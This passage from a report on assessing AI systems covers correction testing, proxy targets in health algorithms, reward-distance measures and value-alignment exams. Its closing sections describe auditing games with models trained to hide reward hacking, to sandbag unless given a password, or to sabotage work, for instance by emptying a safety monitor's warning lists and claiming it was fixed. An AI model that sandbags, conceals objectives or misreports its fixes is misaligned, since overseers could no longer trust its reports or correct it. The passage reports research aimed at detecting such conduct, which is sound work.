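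A claim about learning efficiency therefore has to specify the model version, the reasoning setting, the harness and the set of tasks. The version matters here because the September scores belong to the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

It should also name the resource. At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, which is efficient in experience but not in money. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game attempted, plus $5 for each completed.

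None of these results shows that a system would learn a new care rule from a few hundred files. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects, based on the earlier ARC benchmarks, that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The objection applies to the games too. The city can apply ARC Prize's method to its own files by measuring how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

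### Accepting a correction

Suppose caseworkers discover that the ranking treats any applicant who lives with a spouse as needing little help, even when the spouse is frail too. The vendor adds corrected examples and retrains. An assessor could measure how well the software takes the correction like this, with invented results:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correct | From the report of the fault to the first right answer in live use | 6 working days |
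| Labelled cases needed | Fewest corrected files after which 90% of fresh files with the same fault come out right | 120 |
| Damage to other behaviour | Unrelated files that were right before and are wrong now, divided by those that were right before | 24 of 800, or 3% |

The fresh files matter because software can memorise the 120 corrections and still get the next frail couple wrong. The assessor also needs to count damage separately, because an average can hide it. If the software was right on 800 of 1,000 unrelated files, and the update breaks 24 of those and repairs 30 others, accuracy rises from 80.0 to 80.6 per cent. The vendor can honestly report an improvement even though 24 people now get a wrong answer that they would not have had before the update.

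The same measures work for language models. Model editing changes a model's weights to replace a particular fact or behaviour, and unlearning tries to remove one. If a developer edits a chatbot to give the care office's new phone number, an assessor should ask for the number in several ways and check that the chatbot still gives the right number for the hospital. For unlearning, she has to try to recover the removed material, since the model may still contain it even if it no longer produces it in ordinary use.

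Further training can undo a correction, just as it can undo a language model's safety measures. A correction that works in the home-care vendor's January release should therefore be tested the same way again in April.

*Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design that lets agents detect their own faults as they choose among plans written by a programmer. The agent keeps a description of each action, with the conditions it needs and its expected result. If a Mars rover takes far too long to drive to a waypoint, for example, the result doesn't match the description. After repeated failures, the agent marks the action as deprecated and looks for a substitute, such as another route, or learns a new description of what it can do. A model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations of a rule, can then check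 the repaired plan before the rover uses it.

This position paper reports no experiments, and it leaves open when a repair requires checking the whole agent rather than only the changed part. Stringer and colleagues also concede that learning could break the agent's safety properties, and that nobody could directly verify the learning algorithms at the time. For machines such as drones, where learning from failure is dangerous, they think a controlled stop would be safest. An assessor should therefore time how long operators take to stop such a machine as well as to repair it.

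### Retesting only what may have changed

Repeating every test after every update takes a lot of work, and some systems change without an official update. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) notes that what designers know about a system can stop being true when it adapts to its users' preferences. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, offer a way to update that knowledge with less work. Their assessor starts from a description of what the agent could previously do and queries the agent only about the parts that may have changed.

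The description lists each action with its preconditions and effects. In one example, a rover can collect a rock sample if its battery is at least half full. After an update it needs a full battery, and mission planners who don't know this will send it on trips that fail. For each pair of an action and a relevant fact, the description has one entry for the precondition and one for the effect. Each entry has one of three values: the fact must be true, it must be false, or it plays no part.

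The method, called DAAISy, works in this order:

1. The assessor records a short stretch of the agent's current behaviour.
2. The program marks every entry that the recording contradicts. If the old description said that an action needs a full battery and the agent has just performed it with a half-full one, that entry is out of date.
3. It looks for lost abilities, which are harder to spot because an agent doesn't usually attempt what it can't do. The agent has to run in a mode where it always takes the shortest route to its goal. If the old description allows a shorter route than the one it took, the agent has probably lost something, and the program marks the first action where the two routes differ.
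4. For each marked entry, the program puts questions to the agent's simulator, of the form "what happens if you take these actions from this starting point?" The answers rule out the wrong values.

Nayyar and colleagues tried this on six simulated planning problems, with a recording of only ten actions each time, and compared it with an earlier method that asks about everything. The table shows the average number of questions each method needed to reach the same accuracy when half the entries had changed. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

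| Problem | Entries in the description | Questions from scratch | Questions with DAAISy | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 57% |
| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 81% |

"The same accuracy" was below 100 per cent. The older method always gets the whole description right if it runs to the end, but DAAISy can miss a change that left no trace in the recording, and it missed more as the agents changed more. When more than half the entries had changed, it still got at least 70 per cent of them right in five of the six problems. When everything had changed, Nayyar and colleagues could report only that it got at least half right. They prove that the new description agrees with everything the assessor saw and every answer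 she got, but not that it is correct. They also give no rule for when to abandon the old description and start again.

The assumptions are demanding. Each action must always have the same result, the assessor must see the complete state of the world, and the agent must come with a simulator. The old and new descriptions must also use the same set of facts, so the method could not discover that a rover now reacts to dust if the description has no entry for dust. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) presents a method that relaxes the first assumption by learning a description with probabilities for agents whose actions have uncertain results.

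The assessor of the home-care ranking can use the same idea, even though the ranking isn't an agent that plans. Running both the January and April releases on all 10,000 of last year's files costs almost nothing, but sending nurses to judge who is needy costs money, so she could send them mainly to the applicants who moved into or out of the top tenth. She should add a random sample of the others, in case something outside the software has changed, such as the applicants themselves. If the nurses' old judgments no longer hold for 2 per cent of the others, a sample of 150 would include none of these cases about 5 per cent of the time. Whether such a change ends the certificate depends on the certificate's conditions.

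### What an 80 per cent recovery leaves out

In the invented city, the software puts 80 per cent of high-need applicants in its top tenth. In April the city starts counting help at night as a need, and the share falls to 60 per cent. Nurses then label 500 new files under the new rule, the vendor retrains, and the share returns to 76 per cent. The recovery ratio is

(0.76 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.80,

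so the vendor advertises that its software recovers 80 per cent of the loss.

A worse system that fell from 40 to 20 per cent and climbed back to 36 would also have recovered 80 per cent of its loss, so the certificate should give the shares before the drop, after it and after the recovery. It should also fix the length of the list. The city has places for only a tenth, and if the vendor counted everyone in the top fifth as found, the share would probably rise without any learning.

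The average may also conceal a group that is still getting worse. Here the assessor has tested the software on 500 high-need applicants at each stage:

| Main reason for need | High-need applicants | Found before the change | Found after the change | Found after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical disability | 400 | 320 (80%) | 240 (60%) | 340 (85%) |
| Dementia | 100 | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) | 40 (40%) |
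| All | 500 | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) | 380 (76%) |

Retraining helped people with physical disabilities but made things worse for people with dementia, whose recovery ratio is −100 per cent. Perhaps that group did worse because few of the 500 new files came from them.

The ratio is also less precise than it looks. With 500 test files, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 76 per cent figure runs from about 72 to 80 per cent. Even if the other two shares were exact, the recovery could be from 61 to 99 per cent.

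Labelling 500 files also takes ten working weeks if the nurses can visit ten applicants a day. About 190 high-need people apply in that time, and the software misses roughly 38 more of them than it would have before the change. A system that recovered only 70 per cent of the loss, but in a week, might serve the city better.

The biggest problem is that the starting figure of 80 per cent may be the wrong target. The city changed what counts as need, so the 80 per cent and the 76 per cent refer to different sets of people. The assessor could ask the vendor to train a fresh model on several thousand files under the new rule and test it. If the fresh model finds 77 per cent, the software has recovered 94 per cent of what was possible with those files. If it finds 95 per cent, the software has recovered less than half.

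## Judging whether the objective is the right one

Retraining doesn't help if the software is learning to predict the wrong thing. The home-care vendor built its ranking to predict the cost of care, so the city's claim about adequacy holds only if the applicants whose care costs the most are usually those who need it most. To test that claim, the assessor has to trace how the city's purpose was translated into the numbers the software was trained to predict.

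### From the purpose to the training signal

In the invented city this happened in three stages:

1. The council voted to give home care to the people who would suffer most without it. This is the purpose.
2. The vendor wrote a specification that tells its engineers to rank applicants by the expected cost of their care over the next twelve months. This is the written objective.
3. The engineers gave the software one number for each past applicant, the total of the invoices the city paid for her in the year after she applied. This is the training signal.

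To check whether the objective fits the purpose, the assessor looks for people whom the objective would rank wrongly even if the software predicted perfectly. The woman with dementia is one example, and caseworkers and carers' groups can suggest others. The assessor must then compare costs with nurses' judgments of need to find out how common such people are, and determine whether another target would serve them better.

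To check that the training signal matches the objective, the verifier can pick 50 past applicants, add up their invoices and compare the totals with the training file. Suppose one applicant moved to another city after three months, and that city paid for her care from then on. The file records a low cost, so the software learns that people like her need little care. The specification was clear enough, but the data didn't follow it. Behavioural tests are needed to check separately whether the trained software pursues the signal.

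### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines real software with the same target. American hospitals and insurers use such tools to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, they score about 200 million people a year. The programmes should go to the patients who would benefit most. Developers assume these patients have the greatest needs, and use future cost to measure need.

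The researchers had unusually good access to the software's inputs, predictions and objective, and to what later happened to the patients. They followed 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. For its programme, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race as an input.

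Obermeyer and colleagues compared the costs and health of black and white patients who had the same score. They used costs from the year the software was predicting, and measured health mainly by counting active chronic conditions.

| At the same risk score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
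| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Blood-pressure readings and blood tests for conditions such as diabetes and anaemia showed the same pattern. An assessor who tested only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

The bias arose because the software predicted the cost of care rather than illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients', so software that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate black patients' illness. Since all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible reasons for the gap, such as transport, demands from jobs and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination.

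The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target, and tested them on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table describes the top 3 per cent of patients under each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
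| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models perform about equally well by the usual measures, but the share of black patients nearly doubles depending on which target is chosen.

The study's headline figure, a larger increase that would take the share of black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. They used illnesses recorded during the year in question, which no software could have known in advance, so 46.5 per cent is not a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

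The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with a target that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84 per cent.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent. A vendor who promises that caseworkers will catch the ranking's mistakes should have to show that they do.

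The new target is still a proxy because it counts only diagnosed chronic conditions, and people who see doctors less may have fewer diagnoses. The study also assumes, as the developers did, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The health software learned from a single number per patient. A system that acts step by step usually learns from a reward function, which gives points for each move. The rule it follows to choose moves is called its policy. An assessor may want to compare the developer's reward function with one that better expresses the system's purpose.

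She can't do this by looking at the points. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and leaves the best policy as it was. Developers also add hints, a practice known as potential shaping, to help a system learn faster. They give each situation *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount, meaning that a point earned one step later counts only γ times as much. Over a long run the extras cancel, except for an amount that depends on where the system started. Every policy gains or loses that same amount, so the best one stays the best.

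A hypothetical robot carries meals from a depot to a ward. Reward A gives it one point per delivery. Reward B adds potential-based shaping to Reward A, with a potential of 0 at the depot and 2 at the ward. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to ward | 1 | 2 | 0.375 |
| Ward to depot | 0 | −2 | 0.125 |
| Stay at depot | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
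| Stay at ward | 0 | −1 | −0.125 |

The best policy under both rewards is to shuttle back and forth forever, even though Reward B seems to penalize the robot for going back to fetch another meal.

### The EPIC distance

The last column comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). Its measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has three steps.

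1. Put each reward in a standard form, which removes the shaping. For a move from *s* to *s*′ by action *a*, this is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[γ*R*(*s*′, *A*, *S*′) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S*′)]. E is an average over situations *S* and *S*′ and actions *A* drawn at random. Raising the potential of *s* lowers the reward for every move out of *s*. It lowers the average that the formula subtracts by just as much, so the change cancels. The same happens with *s*′.
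2. Compute the correlation *r* between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of moves. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.
3. Take the square root of (1 − *r*)/2.

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. If *r* is 0.8, the distance is √0.1, or about 0.32. For the robot, the raw points have a correlation of 0.88, which would give a distance of 0.25, but the standard forms are identical, so the distance is 0.

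Evaluators usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. It goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option. Comparing the learned reward directly with the correct one would reveal the mistake.

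They also prove an upper limit on regret, the reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The limit shrinks to zero as the distance does, but it is loose. With a discount of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the distance times the typical size of a reward. If every reward is 1 or −1, the limit at a distance of 0.32 is at least 512, which is more than the largest possible loss of 200.

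Experiments give better support. In a simulated maze, Gleave and colleagues measured how far several reward functions were from the true one, then trained policies on each and scored the policies by the true reward. Scores nearer zero are better. They also used a second maze with the wall in a different place.

| Reward used for training | Distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score in the new maze |
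|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from examples labelled with rewards | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons between runs | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from expert behaviour, using states only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from expert behaviour, using states and actions | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", which the researchers designed to fool the measure | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

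The distance separates good rewards from bad ones, even in a maze that wasn't used to learn the rewards. It is less useful for ranking the bad ones, since two rewards with a distance of 0.40 led to quite different scores in the new maze. The training data also came from a program with access to the true reward, so human judgments might give less clear results.

An assessor should worry about the Mirage row. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The distances above use a mixture of random and expert moves. With random moves alone, which seldom reach that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of any learned reward. With expert moves alone, it was practically zero. A vendor who chooses the mix of moves can therefore hide a serious fault, much as a set of test files with no dementia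 cases would.

### What STARC repairs

EPIC ignores how the environment works so that its results carry over to new environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore scores a learned reward on moves outside its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. EPIC can also rate two rewards as different when they are equivalent in practice. Suppose a door opens half the time when a robot pushes it. One reward gives the robot a point for every push, and another gives two points only if the door opens. On average they give the same number of points, so they favour the same behaviour, but their EPIC distance can be above zero.

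*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards that use the environment's actual transition probabilities. The first step puts each reward in a standard form, which removes shaping and differences like the one in the door example. The second divides each reward by its overall size, and the third measures the gap between the results. The distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

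STARC also measures loss differently. EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards, which can be misleading when the best and worst policies score almost the same. A loss of two points is serious if those policies are only three points apart. Skalse and colleagues express the loss as a share of that gap. They prove that the STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst case, so a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means that some policy change that looks like an improvement would cause a large loss.

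Gleave and colleagues argued that no distance could set a lower limit on loss in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by calculating the distance for a specified environment. A certificate that cites a STARC distance therefore has to name that environment in its operating conditions.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and found a correlation with regret of 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance, or 0.873 with a different way of measuring size. For a simulated robot arm, whose positions vary continuously, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked four rewards correctly but gave 0.90 for a pair whose true distance was 0. An assessor could use such estimates to judge which of two rewards is closer to a reference, but not to apply a fixed pass mark.

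### When the reference is what people dispute

All these distances need a reference reward, and Gleave and colleagues say one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger clusters, because several methods have reached a similar answer. That approach could fail in health care. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used risk tools, it judged them all by how well they predicted cost. Tools built for that purpose would probably cluster tightly even though their target is wrong.

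Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, make the deeper objection that mathematics alone can't settle what a system should aim for, because the people affected may have no shared standard. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options matter about equally but in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. The city might have to give its last place to either the woman with dementia, whose husband is close to collapse, or a man who lives alone and falls every month. More data about them might not settle who should get it.

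Dobbe and colleagues see problems with the proposal to let software learn people's preferences from their behaviour. They argue that behaviour can be hard to observe, and that watching people closely enough may mean surveillance or manipulation. The approach also assumes that there is a right answer to discover. In their view, developers and the people affected have to work out the standard together, and dissent is part of the evidence. They want channels for people to challenge the specification throughout development, and they want to keep open the option of not building the system.

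Measurement is still useful. The maker of the health software had a reasonable case for predicting cost until somebody measured the consequences, and then it began work on a new target. But the measurements didn't determine which target to choose. Predicting chronic conditions found more illness, while predicting total cost found more of the spending, and a hospital that cares about both has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

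An assessor can leave that decision to others and still have something to certify. She can attest that a named body chose the objective by a stated procedure, that it saw the alternatives, and that the drawbacks it accepted are the ones she measured. She can attest to these as facts, but she can't attest that the objective is right, and the certificate shouldn't imply that it is. Dobbe and colleagues could still fairly object that the known drawbacks are only those somebody thought to look for. If nobody asked carers what the ranking misses, the list of drawbacks will be short and the certificate will make a contested choice look neutral.

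### Writing the choice down

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a document for recording such choices. In a reward report, developers state what a system is built to optimise and the assumptions behind that choice, and they update the report as the system changes. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, apply the idea to public policy. Gilbert also co-wrote *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*.

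The home-care ranking doesn't learn from rewards, but the same kind of report would suit it. It could contain:

- the purpose in the council's own words, with the date of the vote
- the target and the records behind it, including what they leave out, such as unpaid care by relatives
- the other targets that the vendor tried, with the results for each group of applicants
- the objections that people raised, and the council's answers
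- the events that would reopen the choice, such as a new rule about help at night.

The assessor can check most of the report's claims against minutes, payment records and her own tests. She should also ask the objectors whether it describes their objections fairly. A complete report can still defend a bad objective, but people who disagree with the objective will know which claims to dispute.

### Who may set the tolerable figure

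Suppose the city hires extra nurses for one year to assess all 10,000 applicants. Of the 1,000 applicants with the highest predicted costs, 550 are also among the 1,000 with the highest assessed needs. Selecting by predicted cost therefore gives 45 per cent of the places to people outside the neediest 1,000 and leaves 450 of the neediest without a place.

The cost predictions would not have looked alarming on a measure like EPIC. A ranking is a one-off choice with no shaping to remove, so the nearest equivalent to EPIC is the plain correlation between predicted cost and need. Suppose both followed a bell curve and their correlation was 0.8, which corresponds to a distance of 0.32. The top tenth by predicted cost would then include about 56 per cent of the top tenth by need, so nearly half the places would go to people outside the top tenth by need.

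The 45 per cent also combines two faults, one in the target and one in the predictions. If the assessor replaces predicted costs with actual ones, excluding the cost of home care itself, the overlap might rise to 700. The target would then account for 300 of the misallocated places, and prediction errors for the other 150. An overlap of 70 per cent would still fail the city's adequacy claim, which required 40 people out of 50.

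Whether a figure is tolerable depends partly on the best one possible. If two teams of nurses agree on only 850 of the neediest 1,000 people, the city can't expect software to match either team much better than that. It also matters who is passed over, because passing over the 10th neediest person for the 6,000th does far more harm than passing over the 990th for the 1,010th. And as with the software's recovery after retraining, the result for people with dementia may be much worse than the average.

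The council should set the figure, because it answers to applicants and to the taxpayers who fund the places, and it has to stay within the law on discrimination. The vendor shouldn't set it, because a lenient figure helps it sell software. The assessor can measure the overlap, but nobody elected her to decide how many needy people may go without care. Dobbe and colleagues' argument implies that a council vote alone isn't enough. The council should first hear from the people whom the ranking affects, including those, like the exhausted husband, who never applied for anything. It should also fix the figure before it sees the result, or it may come to tolerate 45 per cent simply because the software achieved it.

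The council will need to know its alternatives. At ten visits a day, the city's usual nurses would take about four years to assess every applicant. But suppose 850 of the neediest 1,000 are among the 2,500 applicants with the highest predicted costs. The nurses could visit only those 2,500, in 250 working days, and choose from them. About 15 per cent of the places would then go to the wrong people, instead of 45 per cent. Some applicants would wait much longer for a decision, and the council would have to say whether the better selection justifies the delay.

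## Testing whether the system pursues its objective

Even if the council settles on a target and the vendor builds the ranking around it, the assessor still has to check that the software pursues that target. For the home-care ranking, the test on old files and the comparison with her sealed copy largely do this, because the software only scores files. An agent that acts step by step, or a language model that answers whatever people type, will encounter situations that no test included, so the assessor has to infer how it will behave in them from the behaviour she has seen.

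### An exam for an agent's values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest exam that would settle the matter, something like a driving test. They judge an agent by what its behaviour costs the person it works for, whereas EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions. An agent is aligned to within ε if

*V*best(*s*) − *V*agent(*s*) ≤ ε for every starting situation *s*.

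*V*best(*s*) is the highest expected reward that any policy could achieve from *s*, and *V*agent(*s*) is the expected reward of the agent's policy from *s*, both measured with the person's reward function. The tester chooses ε, the largest loss she will tolerate, and an ε of zero means exact alignment. The condition covers every starting situation, so an agent fails if it does well on average but badly when it starts in one corner of a building.

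The basic exam rests on two assumptions. The person and the agent both score outcomes by a weighted sum of the same features, and the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks whatever its own reward function rates highest. Take the robot that carries meals to a hospital ward, and suppose its two features are meals delivered and meals that arrive hot. The person's weights are (2, 1), so a delivered meal is worth two points and a hot one earns an extra point. The tester asks the robot to choose between delivery rounds:

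- **Question 1.** Six meals with one hot, or five meals with one hot? The first round has one more delivered meal and the same number of hot ones, a difference of (1, 0).
- **Question 2.** Five meals with four hot, or six meals with one hot? The difference is (−1, 3).

Multiplying the weights by the differences shows how much better each robot rates the first round in each question.

| Weights (delivered, hot) | Question 1 | Question 2 | Result |
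|---|---|---|---|
| Person: (2, 1) | 2 | −2 + 3 = 1 | Sets the right answers |
| Robot: (3, 2) | 3 | −3 + 6 = 3 | Passes |
| Robot: (4, 1) | 4 | −4 + 3 = −1 | Fails question 2 |

Every possible pair of weights can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. Each question corresponds to a straight line through the origin and rules out everything on one side of it. Question 1 rules out robots that put no value on a delivered meal, and Question 2 rules out those that value a delivered meal at least three times as much as a hot one. The robots that pass both have weights in the remaining wedge.

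The weights (1, 100) also lie in that wedge, although a robot with those weights would choose almost entirely by heat. This is harmless if the two questions cover every choice the robot will face. But if it has to choose between six meals with three hot and five meals with four hot, it will pick the second, although the person prefers the first by a point. Brown and colleagues therefore work out a question for every choice between a best action and a worse one, then discard the redundant questions. In one simulated world, a robot crosses white squares to reach a green goal and should stay out of blue water. Two questions were enough to check any robot in that world that meets the assumptions.

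The robot has to strictly prefer the right answer, because if its weights were (0, 0), every plan would tie for best, including the person's favourite.

### Two queries for infinitely many environments

Passing the exam shows alignment only in the environment for which the tester wrote it. Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can be enough for infinitely many environments. These must share the same situations and the same reward for the person, but the actions, their results, the discount and the starting points can all differ. The features no longer matter. The proof works like this:

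1. The tester rescales the person's rewards so that the worst situation scores 0 and the best scores 1.
2. She builds an artificial environment. In every other situation, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble, which leads to the best situation with probability α and to the worst one otherwise. If a situation is worth 0.6, staying is better whenever α is below 0.6.
3. In the first environment, she sets α slightly below each situation's score, so the agent should stay everywhere. In the second, she sets it slightly above, so the agent should gamble everywhere.
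4. An agent that does both must value each situation within that margin of the person's score. If the margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount, the agent can't lose more than ε.

If the discount is 0.9 and ε is 1 out of a possible total of 10, the margin is 0.05. In the situation worth 0.6, the agent faces gambles of 0.55 and 0.65.

The tester needs only two queries however many situations there are, but each query returns the agent's choice in every situation, so with 10,000 situations she has to read about 20,000 choices. She also needs to know the person's reward function exactly and be able to build any environment she likes. The agent must also follow the same reward function in her strange gambling environments as it does at work, which a tester of language models can't assume.

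The guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent is rational. Without that assumption, Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment for a black-box agent, because an agent that acts at random might choose well every time by chance. A robot that makes a bad choice once in 1,000 would get through 500 random checks without a mistake about 61 per cent of the time.

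The experiments show the same divide. In random grid worlds, tests based on the agent's weights or its stated preferences between routes caught every misaligned agent, while tests based only on its next move at selected squares sometimes missed one. The most accurate of the next-move tests, which covered every step along informative routes, was nearly perfect but needed more questions than one that used single squares.

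Brown and colleagues then tried a driving simulator, where they had to build the test from people's preferences between short drives because nobody had written down a reward function. With a simulated person, the best tests were always right, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions the person had answered. With real preferences, which came from the researchers themselves, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent on a set of reward functions chosen to be roughly half good and half bad. Even that figure is uncertain, because the researchers decided which reward functions were good by watching a drive and judging whether it looked reasonable, a procedure they call "unjustified".

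### Looking for an objective that somebody planted

A language model has no list of reward weights that a tester could read or narrow down by asking questions, so researchers have borrowed a method from security. In what they call an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it. Because the first team knows the fault, the game tests the auditors more than the model.

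Marks and colleagues proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to game its scores (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). All four teams examined the same model, and the test included no models without a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often teams would report one that did not exist.

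*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys. A model sandbags when it does worse on a test than it could. In this project, whose members were mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, three or four people trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the referee confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were decoys, which did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

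The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect deception. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models, largely because the odd habits looked suspicious. The sandbagger that had learned to imitate a real, weaker model was especially hard to distinguish from a model that lacked the ability.

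In the second phase, the auditors had 80 more hours and could train the models. They got two out of five right, still fewer than random guessing would get on average. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. The technique is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for proving it, which is still useful to an assessor who only wants to know what a model can do.

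A later game went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's routine pre-release checks would catch a model that sabotages the company. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting test data, and prepared two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from some 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as in a real audit, and a researcher then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model.

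The researcher was essential because the agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but its averages and summary also covered thousands of other conversations, many with milder faults, which obscured the serious ones. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

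The saboteurs in that game made no effort to hide. One was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, and it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed. The saboteurs also sabotaged some coding tasks outside Anthropic, which made the sabotage easier to find. But the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the game harder.

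### Automated auditors and sets of faulty models

Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, whereas an AI agent can start afresh as often as the experimenter likes. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that carry out such audits.

- The first investigates a model freely. It solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of runs, often because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many copies at once and pooled what they found, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading activations and for searching the training data mattered most.
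- The second builds a test for a named behaviour. In 88 per cent of runs, its test told a model with the planted behaviour from one without it.
- The third holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It brought out seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review a large pile of suspicious transcripts.

Anthropic developed the first agent on the same game that it used to score it, so 42 per cent may flatter the agent.

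*AuditBench* is meant to give such agents more varied practice. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including agreeing with users even when they are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They planted each behaviour in four versions of the same open model, making 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and the other two from 40,000 invented documents about the model. The researchers trained all four not to confess by having them copy discreet answers, and in one version of each pair they also penalised revealing answers.

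An investigating agent, built on a small Claude model, questioned each target model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best added tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by making the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, from many varied openings written by a helper model. Another tool, which nudged the target's activations towards honesty, lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent because it often made the target report faults it didn't have.

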